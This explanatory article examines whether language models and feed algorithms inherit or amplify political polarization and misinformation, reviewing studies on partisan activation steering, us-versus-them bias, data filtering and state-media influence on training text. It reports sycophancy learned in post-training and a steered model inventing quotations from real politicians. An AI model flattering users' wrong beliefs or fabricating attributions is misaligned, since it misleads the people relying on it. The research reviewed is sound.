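# Do AI systems inherit and amplify human division and misinformation?

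## What it means for AI to inherit or amplify human division

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language learn from records of what people have written and done. Much of that material consists of arguments between political camps, and some of it is false. Companies then put these systems in social media feeds, search and chat windows, where people form opinions. The systems may pass on human division and falsehood at about the same strength, amplify them, or weaken them. Researchers can measure the effect, which depends heavily on the kind of system.

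A social media feed mostly selects among posts that others have written. Its software can change how often a user sees a hostile post or a false rumor, but it cannot make one up. A chatbot writes a new answer for one person at a time, and the answer depends on what that person has just typed. It can state a falsehood that nobody ever wrote, and it can agree with a conservative in one conversation and a liberal in the next. A text generator may be the same model as the chatbot, but somebody publishes its output to readers who never asked for it. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier digital technology mainly affected which human words people saw, whereas language models take part in the writing. Applying a finding about feeds to chatbots therefore requires further argument.

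### How language models and feeds are made

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of text. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes when the predictions are wrong. Before training, developers collect and clean the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes teams that filter out harmful material, remove duplicates and try to balance topics and sources. The model therefore learns from an edited version of what people wrote.

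In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. To predict how a partisan rant continues, it has to learn the patterns of partisan rants, and the same holds for encyclopedia articles and conspiracy forums. The training objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, except where truth makes text easier to predict. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training data.

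Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of the behavior they want, and then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters pick the better of two candidate answers. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust the language model toward answers that score well (a later section gives the mathematics). For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward answers that a program has checked. Few political questions allow such a check, so training on them depends more on the judgment of raters, or of whatever stands in for them.

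The public uses systems built around models. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. If a chatbot repeats a false claim, the claim may have come from pretraining or from a web page the system had just retrieved.

A ranking algorithm selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, scoring every post for every user would take too much computation, so a first step that needs less computation gathers a limited set of candidates. A second model scores each candidate for relevance, and the program sorts them by score. Relevance largely means predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Other programs suggest accounts to follow, flag abusive posts and reduce repetition in the feed. The user's reactions then become training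 data, so the posts shown earlier partly determine which posts are shown later.

### Two kinds of polarization, and two words for falsehood

Political scientists use "polarization" in at least two senses. Ideological polarization is a growing gap between groups' positions on issues such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political group, however far apart the groups' positions are. Either can occur among politicians or the general public. Iakovlev (2025), in *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, notes that scholars have mostly studied ideological polarization among politicians and affective polarization among citizens.

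The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate each party. The gap is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other, so someone who rates them 75 and 30 has a gap of 45 degrees. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average gap in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey, rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. The gap grew because people cooled toward the other party, not because they warmed to their own. In interviews, the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), and people who filled in the survey by themselves gave ratings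 about 6 to 8 points lower. The same article cautions that a low rating should not be read as hatred, because the question is about warmth and favorability, and respondents may be thinking of party leaders rather than their neighbors.

Ideological and affective polarization can move in opposite directions. Iyengar and colleagues treat them as distinct, though connected, and cite settings in which dislike grew while disagreement on the issues shrank. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues found that after the release of ChatGPT, comments on Reddit's largest political forum moved further apart in ideology but became less hostile in tone. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reviews survey evidence from 53 countries that links high affective polarization, but not ideological polarization, with democratic backsliding, the erosion of democratic institutions. This correlation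 doesn't establish which causes the other. The claim that AI "polarizes" people is still incomplete unless it specifies which kind of polarization it means.

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent of those who spread them. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong election date has produced misinformation. If a campaign uses a model to put the same wrong date in ten thousand messages to keep people from voting, that is disinformation, even if the wording is identical. Some misinformation is also divisive, but a false claim about vitamins may not change how people feel about political parties, and an accurate report of a crime can inflame one group against another.

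### Inheritance, amplification and the choice of comparison

Inheritance, as the word is used here, means that a pattern in human data reappears in an AI system's output at about the same strength. Amplification means that the pattern is stronger in the output, or in the audience, than in some stated comparison. A simple ratio expresses the difference:

amplification ratio = rate in the output ÷ rate in the reference

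If 20% of the posts people write on a platform are hostile but 30% of the posts in the feed are, the system amplifies hostility by a ratio of 1.5 (30 ÷ 20). A ratio near 1 would count as inheritance, and one below 1 would mean the system dampens the pattern. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar measure, which compares how many users a set of posts reaches under two kinds of feed. The result is expressed as a percentage above parity, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes 50%.

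A system with a ratio of 1 can still be biased. Research on classifiers, programs that assign labels to images or other data, has long compared a model's bias with the bias in its training data, and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) stresses that a model that adds no bias can still keep the bias it learned. The ratio also doesn't measure how many more hostile posts people see. If hostile posts rise from 0.2% to 0.3% of a feed, the ratio is again 1.5, but a person who reads a hundred posts a day sees one extra hostile post every ten days, compared with ten extra a day in the first example. For this reason, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, use the difference between the two rates alongside the ratio. A text generator that writes hostile posts at the same rate as humans has a ratio of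 1, but it may still double the number of hostile posts in circulation by adding to the total number of posts.

Someone also has to decide what counts as hostile or divisive. Morosini and colleagues label a post polarizing only if it distinguishes between groups and sets them in a moral conflict, for example through blame or threat, so merely mentioning a party is not enough. A looser definition would change both rates, and perhaps the ratio between them.

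The largest choice, though, is the reference. Suppose the users of the invented platform follow unusually combative accounts. The same feed then yields three different verdicts:

| What the feed (30% hostile) is compared with | Hostile share there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people write on the platform | 20% | 1.5 |
| A plain list, newest first, of posts from accounts these users follow | 35% | 0.86 |
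| The same feed under a different ranking design | 24% | 1.25 |

All three are correct. They answer different questions.

Comparing a system's output with the human data behind it can show what the system adds. For a language model, that data is the training text, and the comparison is difficult because developers disclose little about it. The text also represents the public poorly, because people who write a lot online differ from those who do not. A model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still be more quarrelsome than the public.

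One way to judge whether AI amplifies division is to compare what people see with what they would have seen without it. For feeds, the usual baseline is a chronological list. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, object that such a list is not neutral, because it rewards accounts that post often and has no defense against spam. If past ranking helped certain accounts gain followers, those accounts also reach more people in the chronological list, so the comparison understates how much ranking has amplified them. In a simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm*, accounts that a biased program had favored from the start could even appear to be at a disadvantage. The alternative is even harder to identify for chatbots, because one user would otherwise have read a newspaper, another would have watched a partisan video, and a third would not have looked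 into the matter at all.

Researchers can compare a system with another design the company could have built, such as a feed with a different ranking rule, or compare a model before and after post-training. This kind of comparison is the most useful for decisions, because a company or regulator can act on the result, but it doesn't show whether both designs make things worse than no system at all.

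These choices can reverse a conclusion. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that led users toward extreme items if they clicked at random. When the simulated users followed their own tastes, they consumed fewer extreme items than they would have by choosing freely from the whole catalog. The same algorithm can therefore favor extreme content and reduce its consumption. Random selection can also be a misleading baseline. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) examines two collections. In one of them, random recommendations exceeded the rate of sensitive items in users' own histories by more than any other method tested, while a personalized recommender fell below that rate.

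### Three routes by which division enters

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, describe a path from the structure of society into large data sets, then into trained models, and back into society. Division can enter this path through the data, the training goal, or how people use the system.

AI systems inherit human division most obviously through their data. A model trained on partisan text can reproduce it, and a ranking algorithm trained on past clicks can reproduce the habits behind them. Gaps in the data matter as much as its content, because when little reliable text exists on a subject (a "data void"), unreliable sources can fill the search results and the answers that a chatbot draws from them.

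A training goal can produce a slant that is absent from the data. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a model may learn sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs or actions even when they are wrong. This can happen even if none of the raters is an extremist. Likewise, if arguments draw replies, a feed designed to maximize replies will favor posts that start arguments, even on a platform where most people write calmly.

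The way people use a model can undo care taken in training it. A campaign may instruct an even-handed model to write attack messages, or a user may ask for the arguments on one side only and post the result. Problems that come from the training text, the training goal and use need different remedies. Filtering the training text does not correct a goal that rewards flattery, and a better goal offers limited protection against a customer who words a request for propaganda well.

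In practice, the routes combine. An angry person may write a hostile post and polish it with a chatbot, and the goal the ranking system optimizes for may then determine where the post appears in a feed.

### Why a change in content need not change belief

Most of the ratios above measure what a system writes or shows, not how polarized or misinformed people become. Before a post can polarize or mislead a user, the user has to notice it, take it seriously, and revise an opinion or feeling that may be decades old. Iyengar and colleagues point out that Americans acquire their party loyalty young and rarely change it. Some people share a post to mock it, but the platform still records this as engagement. People who want extreme material can also get it from other sites when a feed shows them less.

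Public statements are also an imperfect guide. If a person posts a political comment drafted by a chatbot, and the draft is more one-sided than the person is, the forum's comments become more polarized even though the person's view hasn't changed. Conversely, a chatbot with a low overall error rate may still give a voter the wrong election date, and the voter may trust it and miss the election.

Field experiments show that changing what people see on social media does not always change their attitudes. Researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, restored chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, and showed users less from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews this earlier work and reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. The paper's own experiment, which re-ranked, replaced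 or added posts on three platforms, narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. That is small on a 100-point scale, but it is more than two years' worth of the average American increase, which the paper puts at 0.6 degrees a year.

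## How language models learn political camps and group bias from text

The web contains confident claims that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs and equally confident claims that it doesn't. A model trained on both usually does not settle on a middle position, because pretraining rewards it for predicting the next words of one particular text, and a text usually has one author with one set of opinions. An article that opens by praising a union leader tends to continue differently from one that opens by mocking him. A model that uses the opening to infer what kind of person is writing will predict the rest better than one that always predicts the average opinion.

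### Contradictory text as a mixture

This behavior can be written as a weighted sum over the camps that might have produced the text:

P(claim given prompt) = sum over camps of P(camp given prompt) × P(claim given camp)

Suppose writers in camp A assert a claim 80% of the time when its subject comes up, and writers in camp B assert it 10% of the time. A model trained on text from both camps will assert the claim more often when the prompt suggests that the writer belongs to camp A.

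| What the prompt suggests | Calculation | Model asserts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: even odds | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 45% |
| 90% likely to be camp A | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 73% |
| 90% likely to be camp B | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 17% |

The 45% means that the model asserts the claim outright in 45 out of 100 answers and omits or denies it in the other 55, rather than hedging the claim in every answer.

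Training encourages a model to use these cues because it penalizes the model for giving the actual text a low probability. With equal amounts of text from both camps, a model that always gives the claim a 45% probability gets an average penalty of 0.99 bits (the usual unit) each time the subject comes up. A model that recognizes the camp every time gets 0.60. It can recognize the camp even if the writer never names a party. If camp A uses some phrase nine times as often as camp B, that phrase alone raises the probability that the writer belongs to camp A from 50% to 90%. The amount of text each camp writes also matters. If camp A writes nine times as much as camp B, a prompt with no cue yields the claim 73% of the time. This is one reason state propaganda in training text, the subject of the next section, can have an effect.

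The model's own words also serve as cues, since it predicts each word from everything before it. If the two camps start out equally likely and the model asserts the claim, the probability of camp A rises to 89% (0.40 ÷ 0.45). The model then has a 72% chance of asserting a second claim with the same 80/10 split. An answer that starts without favoring either camp therefore tends to move into one and stay there.

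Averaged over prompts that resemble the training text, the model repeats each claim at the rate it appears in that text, which is inheritance. But a user whose wording suggests camp A gets the claim 73% of the time, 1.6 times its rate in the text as a whole and slightly below its rate in camp A's own writing. If the company had the program always pick the most likely continuation, that user would get the claim every time.

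The formula is an idealization. Real text comes from thousands of kinds of writers, and the training code contains no reference to camps. Whether anything inside a trained model functions as P(camp given prompt) is a separate question.

### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta released in 2024. Tam used 190,491 tweets, labeled by party, that sitting members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time.

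The model processes text in 32 successive layers, and each layer turns every word into a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. For each layer, Tam then trained a probe, a simple statistical formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that a tweet's author is a Republican. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a tweet's position along that direction is its partisan score.

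Tam graded the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers, had passed 0.92 by layer 14, and was 0.945 at layer 18, or 0.935 on tweets held out of the probe's training. The party signal thus emerges only after the model has combined words into something more abstract than vocabulary. Tam takes the gap between the model's 64.4% accuracy when asked and the probe's AUC of 0.945 to mean that the model holds more partisan information than its answers show. That may be right, but accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the probe was trained on many thousands of labeled tweets while the model was given only the question.

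A probe can find information that the model never uses. Tam therefore changed the activations at layer 18 while the model was writing, either deleting their component along the partisan direction or pushing them toward one party by 15% to 30% of their overall size. Most of the 150 prompts were openings such as "Medicare for All would". The model continued that sentence with praise for a fairer way to insure everyone when pushed left, and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On a $15 minimum wage, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study showing gains for workers when pushed left, and a study by the libertarian Cato Institute showing costs for families when pushed right. It described Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class when pushed left, a representative of the radical left when pushed right, and a senator from Vermont when the partisan component was deleted.

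The model also invented evidence. The rightward text on Medicare for All attributed a forecast of a 20% to 30% tax increase to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, and Tam could not trace such statements to anything the people named had said. The mixture account offers a likely explanation. Partisan articles routinely quote partisan figures, so a model imitating those articles produces both their slant and made-up quotations attributed to plausible names.

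The model's answers to some prompts with no political content changed as well. Asked where to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its recommendations for cars and home energy showed no partisan pattern.

Several of Tam's examples fit less well. Both the leftward and rightward pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced text in which Barack Obama condemned the idea, while the rightward text went on to defend a larger court as constitutional, roughly the reverse of the parties' positions. Deleting the partisan component left a conservative description of Medicare for All and a left-leaning one of Obamacare repeal. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or may reappear in later layers. The paper describes patterns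 and gives examples but reports no success rate, which is enough to call the direction "steerable" but not a "switch".

A further analysis broke the direction into narrower features. One responded to talk of voting rights, and the thirty tweets that activated it most all came from Democrats. Another responded to complaints about the tax authority and immigration enforcement, and its top thirty tweets all came from Republicans. A third, which Tam found harder to interpret, responded almost equally to combative language from both parties. This hints that the model represents hostility partly independently of party.

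The experiment supports the account in part, by showing that the model can tell which camp a text comes from and that changing its internal signal for that camp changes what it writes. Tam also concludes that the model mirrors its user's politics, but the intervention changed the signal directly, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary person's wording would change it in a conversation. A later section covers post-training, a separate cause of agreement with users. The experiment also tested only one model, which has 8 billion weights and is far smaller than those behind current leading chatbots, and it took its definition of partisanship from American politicians on one platform. Tam notes that larger models may spread the same information across several layers, or be harder to steer this way.

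### "We are" and "They are"

Political camps are one case of a more general human habit of favoring one's own group. Social psychologists have found that people do this even when the grouping is arbitrary, such as a preference for the painter Klee over Kandinsky. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested whether language models pick up this habit without any mention of a party or nationality. They had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are," collected 1,000 usable sentences of each kind per model, and used a separate program to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They call it ingroup solidarity if "we" sentences are more often positive, and outgroup hostility if "they" sentences are more often negative.

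For 56 of the models the researchers could enter the two words alone and let the model continue. Across these, Hu and colleagues report that ingroup sentences were 93% more likely to be positive and outgroup sentences 115% more likely to be negative. The tables in the preprint of the same title, by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), show that both figures are odds ratios, 1.93 and 2.15. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for common events they exaggerate the difference between two percentages. The raw shares are easier to read:

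| Label | "We are" | "They are" | Larger share ÷ smaller | Odds ratio (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48% | 32% | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| Negative | 12% | 22% | 1.9 | 2.15 |

A "we" sentence was about 50% more likely to be positive than a "they" sentence, and a "they" sentence was a little under 90% more likely to be negative. Sentences about "them" were still more often positive than negative, so "hostility" here means that the model writes more negatively about "them" than about "us."

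The measure can also give a higher hostility score to a model that is less negative about "them." LLaMA-13B scores 7.90 and OPT-66B scores 2.01, yet 14% of LLaMA-13B's "they" sentences were negative, compared with 36% of OPT-66B's. LLaMA-13B scores high because it wrote almost nothing negative about "us."

Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis for 51 models while holding the topic of each sentence constant, and the effects remained largely the same. This weakens the objection that the cheerful tone of "we" sentences may have little to do with group loyalty, since "we" on the web is often a company advertising itself. However, a sentence that begins with "They are" can still be about a supplier or a pair of shoes rather than a social group.

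To judge whether the models amplify the pattern, the researchers scored human sentences from four large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. The odds ratios for human text were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility, both lower than those for the pooled models. Taken individually, most models did not differ from human text by more than chance could explain (44 of the 56 on solidarity, 42 on hostility). A closer comparison is possible for models whose training text is known. The eight Pythia models have hostility ratios from 1.79 to 2.85, against 1.43 in The Pile, the collection they were trained on. The four GPT-2 models range from 1.80 to 2.45, against 1.66 in a public replica of their training text. This looks like mild amplification, but part of it may come from the test itself, because the models were given only two words to start from, while a human sentence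 usually sits in the middle of a document.

### Personas and Chinese models

If the mixture account is right, naming a camp in the prompt should change the output sharply. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1, by instructing them to consider themselves conservative or liberal before completing the same kinds of sentence. GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 to 100. Outgroup hostility in its own sentences averaged 45 with no persona, 69 with the liberal persona and 87 with the conservative one. For Llama-3.1, the scores were 64, 91 and 95. Liberal personas generally showed as much warmth toward their own side as conservative personas did, or more.

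Without instructions, the model scores below both the liberal and the conservative personas, so it cannot be a blend of those two camps alone. Most people who write "they are" are not engaged in politics at all, and post-training adds the mild voice of an assistant. In the sentences written without a persona, the words closest in use to "they" included "lovely" and "dancing"; under the conservative persona, they included "hypocritical" and "undermining." A short instruction moves the model from the large apolitical part of the mixture to a partisan part.

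The difference between the personas calls for more caution because GPT-4.1's scores differed from human scores by an average of 12.6 points. If it consistently scores one party's vocabulary too high or too low, those errors won't cancel out over many sentences. The scores also describe how models portray conservatives and liberals. Researchers would have to collect the same sentences from actual conservatives and liberals to learn whether the portrayal is a caricature.

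The pattern also appears in Chinese. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, tested ten Chinese models, five base and five post-trained, using Mandarin versions of the prompts and others that named 240 social groups. Nearly all the models favored "us," but often only slightly, with many odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. Base models leaned more toward hostility than solidarity. Post-training often narrowed the gap in tone but had less effect on toxicity, defined as language rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Written Mandarin has a distinct "they" for groups of women, and in several models that form drew more toxic sentences than the default one.

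### From completed sentences to conversations

Few people ask a chatbot to finish the words "They are," so the completion test is useful only if its results carry over at least partly to ordinary use, and the evidence that they do is weak. Even changing the form of the test can change the results a great deal. Gemma-7B-IT, a post-trained model from Google, had a hostility ratio of 8.66 when it continued the bare words, but 1.27 when Hu and colleagues gave it a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence. Filtering out repetitive or very short output adds to the uncertainty. In the Chinese study, this removed more than three quarters of the sentences from the post-trained Qwen3-8B.

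GPT-4 looked almost free of the bias in the context version of the test, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.00. Hu and colleagues also examined two public collections of real conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with 25 models, and pulled out every sentence that began with "We are" or "They are." For the ChatGPT collection, their preprint reports chatbot ratios of 1.71 for solidarity and 1.40 for hostility. The comparison is imperfect because that collection mixes GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. Still, a near-perfect test score does not guarantee low bias in conversations, where users supply the topics and cues and sometimes express hostility themselves.

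The users' own sentences provide another reference:

| Who wrote the sentences | Solidarity (odds ratio) | Hostility (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in web text used for pretraining | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models, completing the bare words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Models, in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The models wrote with about as much ingroup warmth as the people they were talking to, and with clearly less outgroup hostility. Their hostility was about level with that of web text. On this evidence, chatbots in use inherit the human pattern but dampen the hostility users bring, while the same kind of model appears to amplify it when completing bare sentences.

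That reading has limits because the users and models in the table were not writing about matched subjects, and people who use a chatbot to draft complaints may sound angrier in writing than they usually are. The models also wrote more than four times as many of these sentences as the users did, so a lower rate could still mean more hostile sentences in total. The figures also don't show whether a mild reply calms an angry user or simply follows the angry message. The Chinese evidence suggests the opposite but is limited. An early version of the study by Liu and colleagues found stronger bias in ChatGPT's Chinese sentences than in those of its users, but it had only 493 user sentences, and the team now calls its conversation data exploratory.

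### Filtering the data

If models learn group bias from text, changing the text should change the bias, and Hu and colleagues tested this in both directions. They first trained 12 models from the older GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and the hostility ratio from 1.83 to 6.50. The smallest GPT-2 completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican tweets, and wrote that "they" were as despicable as Trump supporters after training on Democratic ones. The training amplified the bias the models already had, but judging whether they became more hostile than the tweets would require the tweets' own ratio.

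The researchers then retrained the smallest GPT-2 on filtered versions of the same tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us," half of the negative ones about "them," or half of both made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more. When they removed all of both, the bias fell to about the original model's level or below, and solidarity almost vanished.

Arithmetic helps explain why partial filtering did so little. If 60% of the sentences about an outgroup are negative and a filter deletes half of those, negative sentences still make up 43% of what remains (30 out of 70). But a thorough filter that judges sentences by their emotional words, as the one in this experiment did, can remove an accurate account of wrongdoing along with an insult, or an ordinary expression of pride along with a boast. Hu and colleagues ask how far developers can go before a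 model stops representing the range of views that people hold.

The evidence that filtering pretraining data reduces group bias is suggestive but not firm. Prama and colleagues found that OLMoE, an open model whose developers published its training sources, scored 70.6% lower on ingroup bias and 78.2% lower on outgroup bias than the average of their five main models. They attribute this to the absence of social media text in its training data. But OLMoE is also much smaller than most of those models, and its sources include a large general web collection, which also contains arguments. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with social media text and once without.

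Developers can also intervene after a model's initial training. The same team trained three older models to prefer balanced judgments about groups over biased ones, which reduced the difference in tone between "us" and "them" by up to 69%. Removing bias from a finished model has worked less well. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) traced the bias in four older open models to a small number of internal connections, mostly in the middle and late layers, roughly where Tam found the partisan signal. Further training rearranged these connections, even when the new text was the works of Shakespeare. Replacing the signals passing through them with signals from altered prompts reduced the bias more than doing the same to randomly chosen connections, but it also made the models worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible endings for everyday situations and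 predicting ordinary text.

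## How propaganda and false claims reach chatbot answers

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer through pretraining or web search. In a web search, the chatbot looks for pages after the user asks a question, copies text from them into the model's prompt, and has the model write an answer from that text. Models also make up falsehoods, and customers can instruct them to mislead, which a later section covers.

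Planting or removing a falsehood works differently in training data than in search results. Text from pretraining can affect any later conversation, and the user gets no link to it. Developers can do little about it except train the model further or build a new one. A web page affects only the answers for which the search engine returns it, but it can do so soon after publication, and it stops when the engine drops it. The two paths also interact, because a model's training affects how it evaluates the pages a search returns.

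### Popular misconceptions

Early research on the training path dealt with everyday myths rather than propaganda. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. It calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model gives it because such answers are common in its training text. The best model tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. The mixture account in the previous section would predict that larger models do worse, because they are better at predicting what people write, and people often write that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis.

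Those models had little or no post-training, and current chatbots are much better at rejecting well-known falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* is now a poor test because its questions and answers have been online since 2021 and are probably in the training text. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni provide newer evidence in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). In June 2026, they asked six models leading questions that assumed recurring false or misleading claims about American elections, such as claims about voting by noncitizens or tampering with voter rolls. No model affirmed such claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged replies in 22% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18%.

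Journalists and officials have refuted these claims many times, so a model can find the refutations in its training text or through search. It has less to draw on when a falsehood is obscure and nobody has refuted it, or when a text is politically slanted but contains no false sentences.

### State media in the training text

A government can influence training text by publishing a lot of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues trace this influence through six studies, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They examine "state-coordinated media," meaning news that the state scripts or curates.

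For the first study, the researchers gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then searched for the same runs of words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text drawn from the web. Of about 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) overlapped enough to suggest copying, about 41 times the number from the Chinese Wikipedia site. That ratio somewhat overstates the state's relative presence, because the researchers identified state material by its wording but Wikipedia documents by their web addresses. When they matched Wikipedia by wording as well, the ratio was 12.

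Matches were more common in documents about politics. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer or the weather stayed near the overall rate. In the mixture formula, the state is one very productive writer on the subjects it cares about, and censorship removes some of the competing writers. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still have kept the other 88%.

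Companies do not publish the training text of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorized. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases this way, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. A model is very unlikely to produce ten particular words by chance, so these models had almost certainly trained on the wording. The test does not show whether memorizing these phrases changes a model's other answers.

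In the third study, researchers tested that directly. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. Every version then got the same English-language post-training. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favorable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did the version trained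 on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This experiment provides the argument's evidence of causation, because the versions differed only in their training text. It is less certain how far the result applies to commercial models. The added articles came at the end of pretraining, where text probably has more influence than if it were scattered throughout, and Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to dilute them. The 80% is also a share of comparisons won, and a model could win many comparisons by small margins. The team repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

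### The same question in two languages

The retrained model's slant was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese, and it also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. This suggested a way to examine commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. If Chinese-language state media affects these models, they should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

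In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. The team then used a language model as the judge and tested four models:

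| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In each company's pair of models, the larger one had the bigger gap. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may describe their government more warmly out of patriotism or caution, even when they aren't following a script, and a model trained on their writing would learn that too. In the training experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese text, which makes state media a plausible cause, but ordinary text also had some effect.

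The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The lower a country's score for press freedom, the more the four models tended to favor its government when asked in the national language instead of English. For the countries with the freest media, the language made little difference or the answers were slightly less favorable in the national language. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead, so the models do not simply give more flattering answers about any government in those languages.

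The original audits ran between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that are now old. Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorization test, the two-language audit and the country comparison on the newest models available at publication, and they posted the results on a companion website. Only the companies could repeat the training experiment on a current commercial model.

The six studies support the claim that models inherit a slant from the text they learn from. None measures whether a model is more favorable to a government than that text, so they leave open whether models amplify the slant. A reader of a party newspaper can see who published it, while a chatbot user gets the same view without the publisher's name, in the voice of a neutral assistant. A government's direct control of a developer can matter as well. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer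 than GPT-4o to 99% of the team's prompts.

### The Pravda network and data voids

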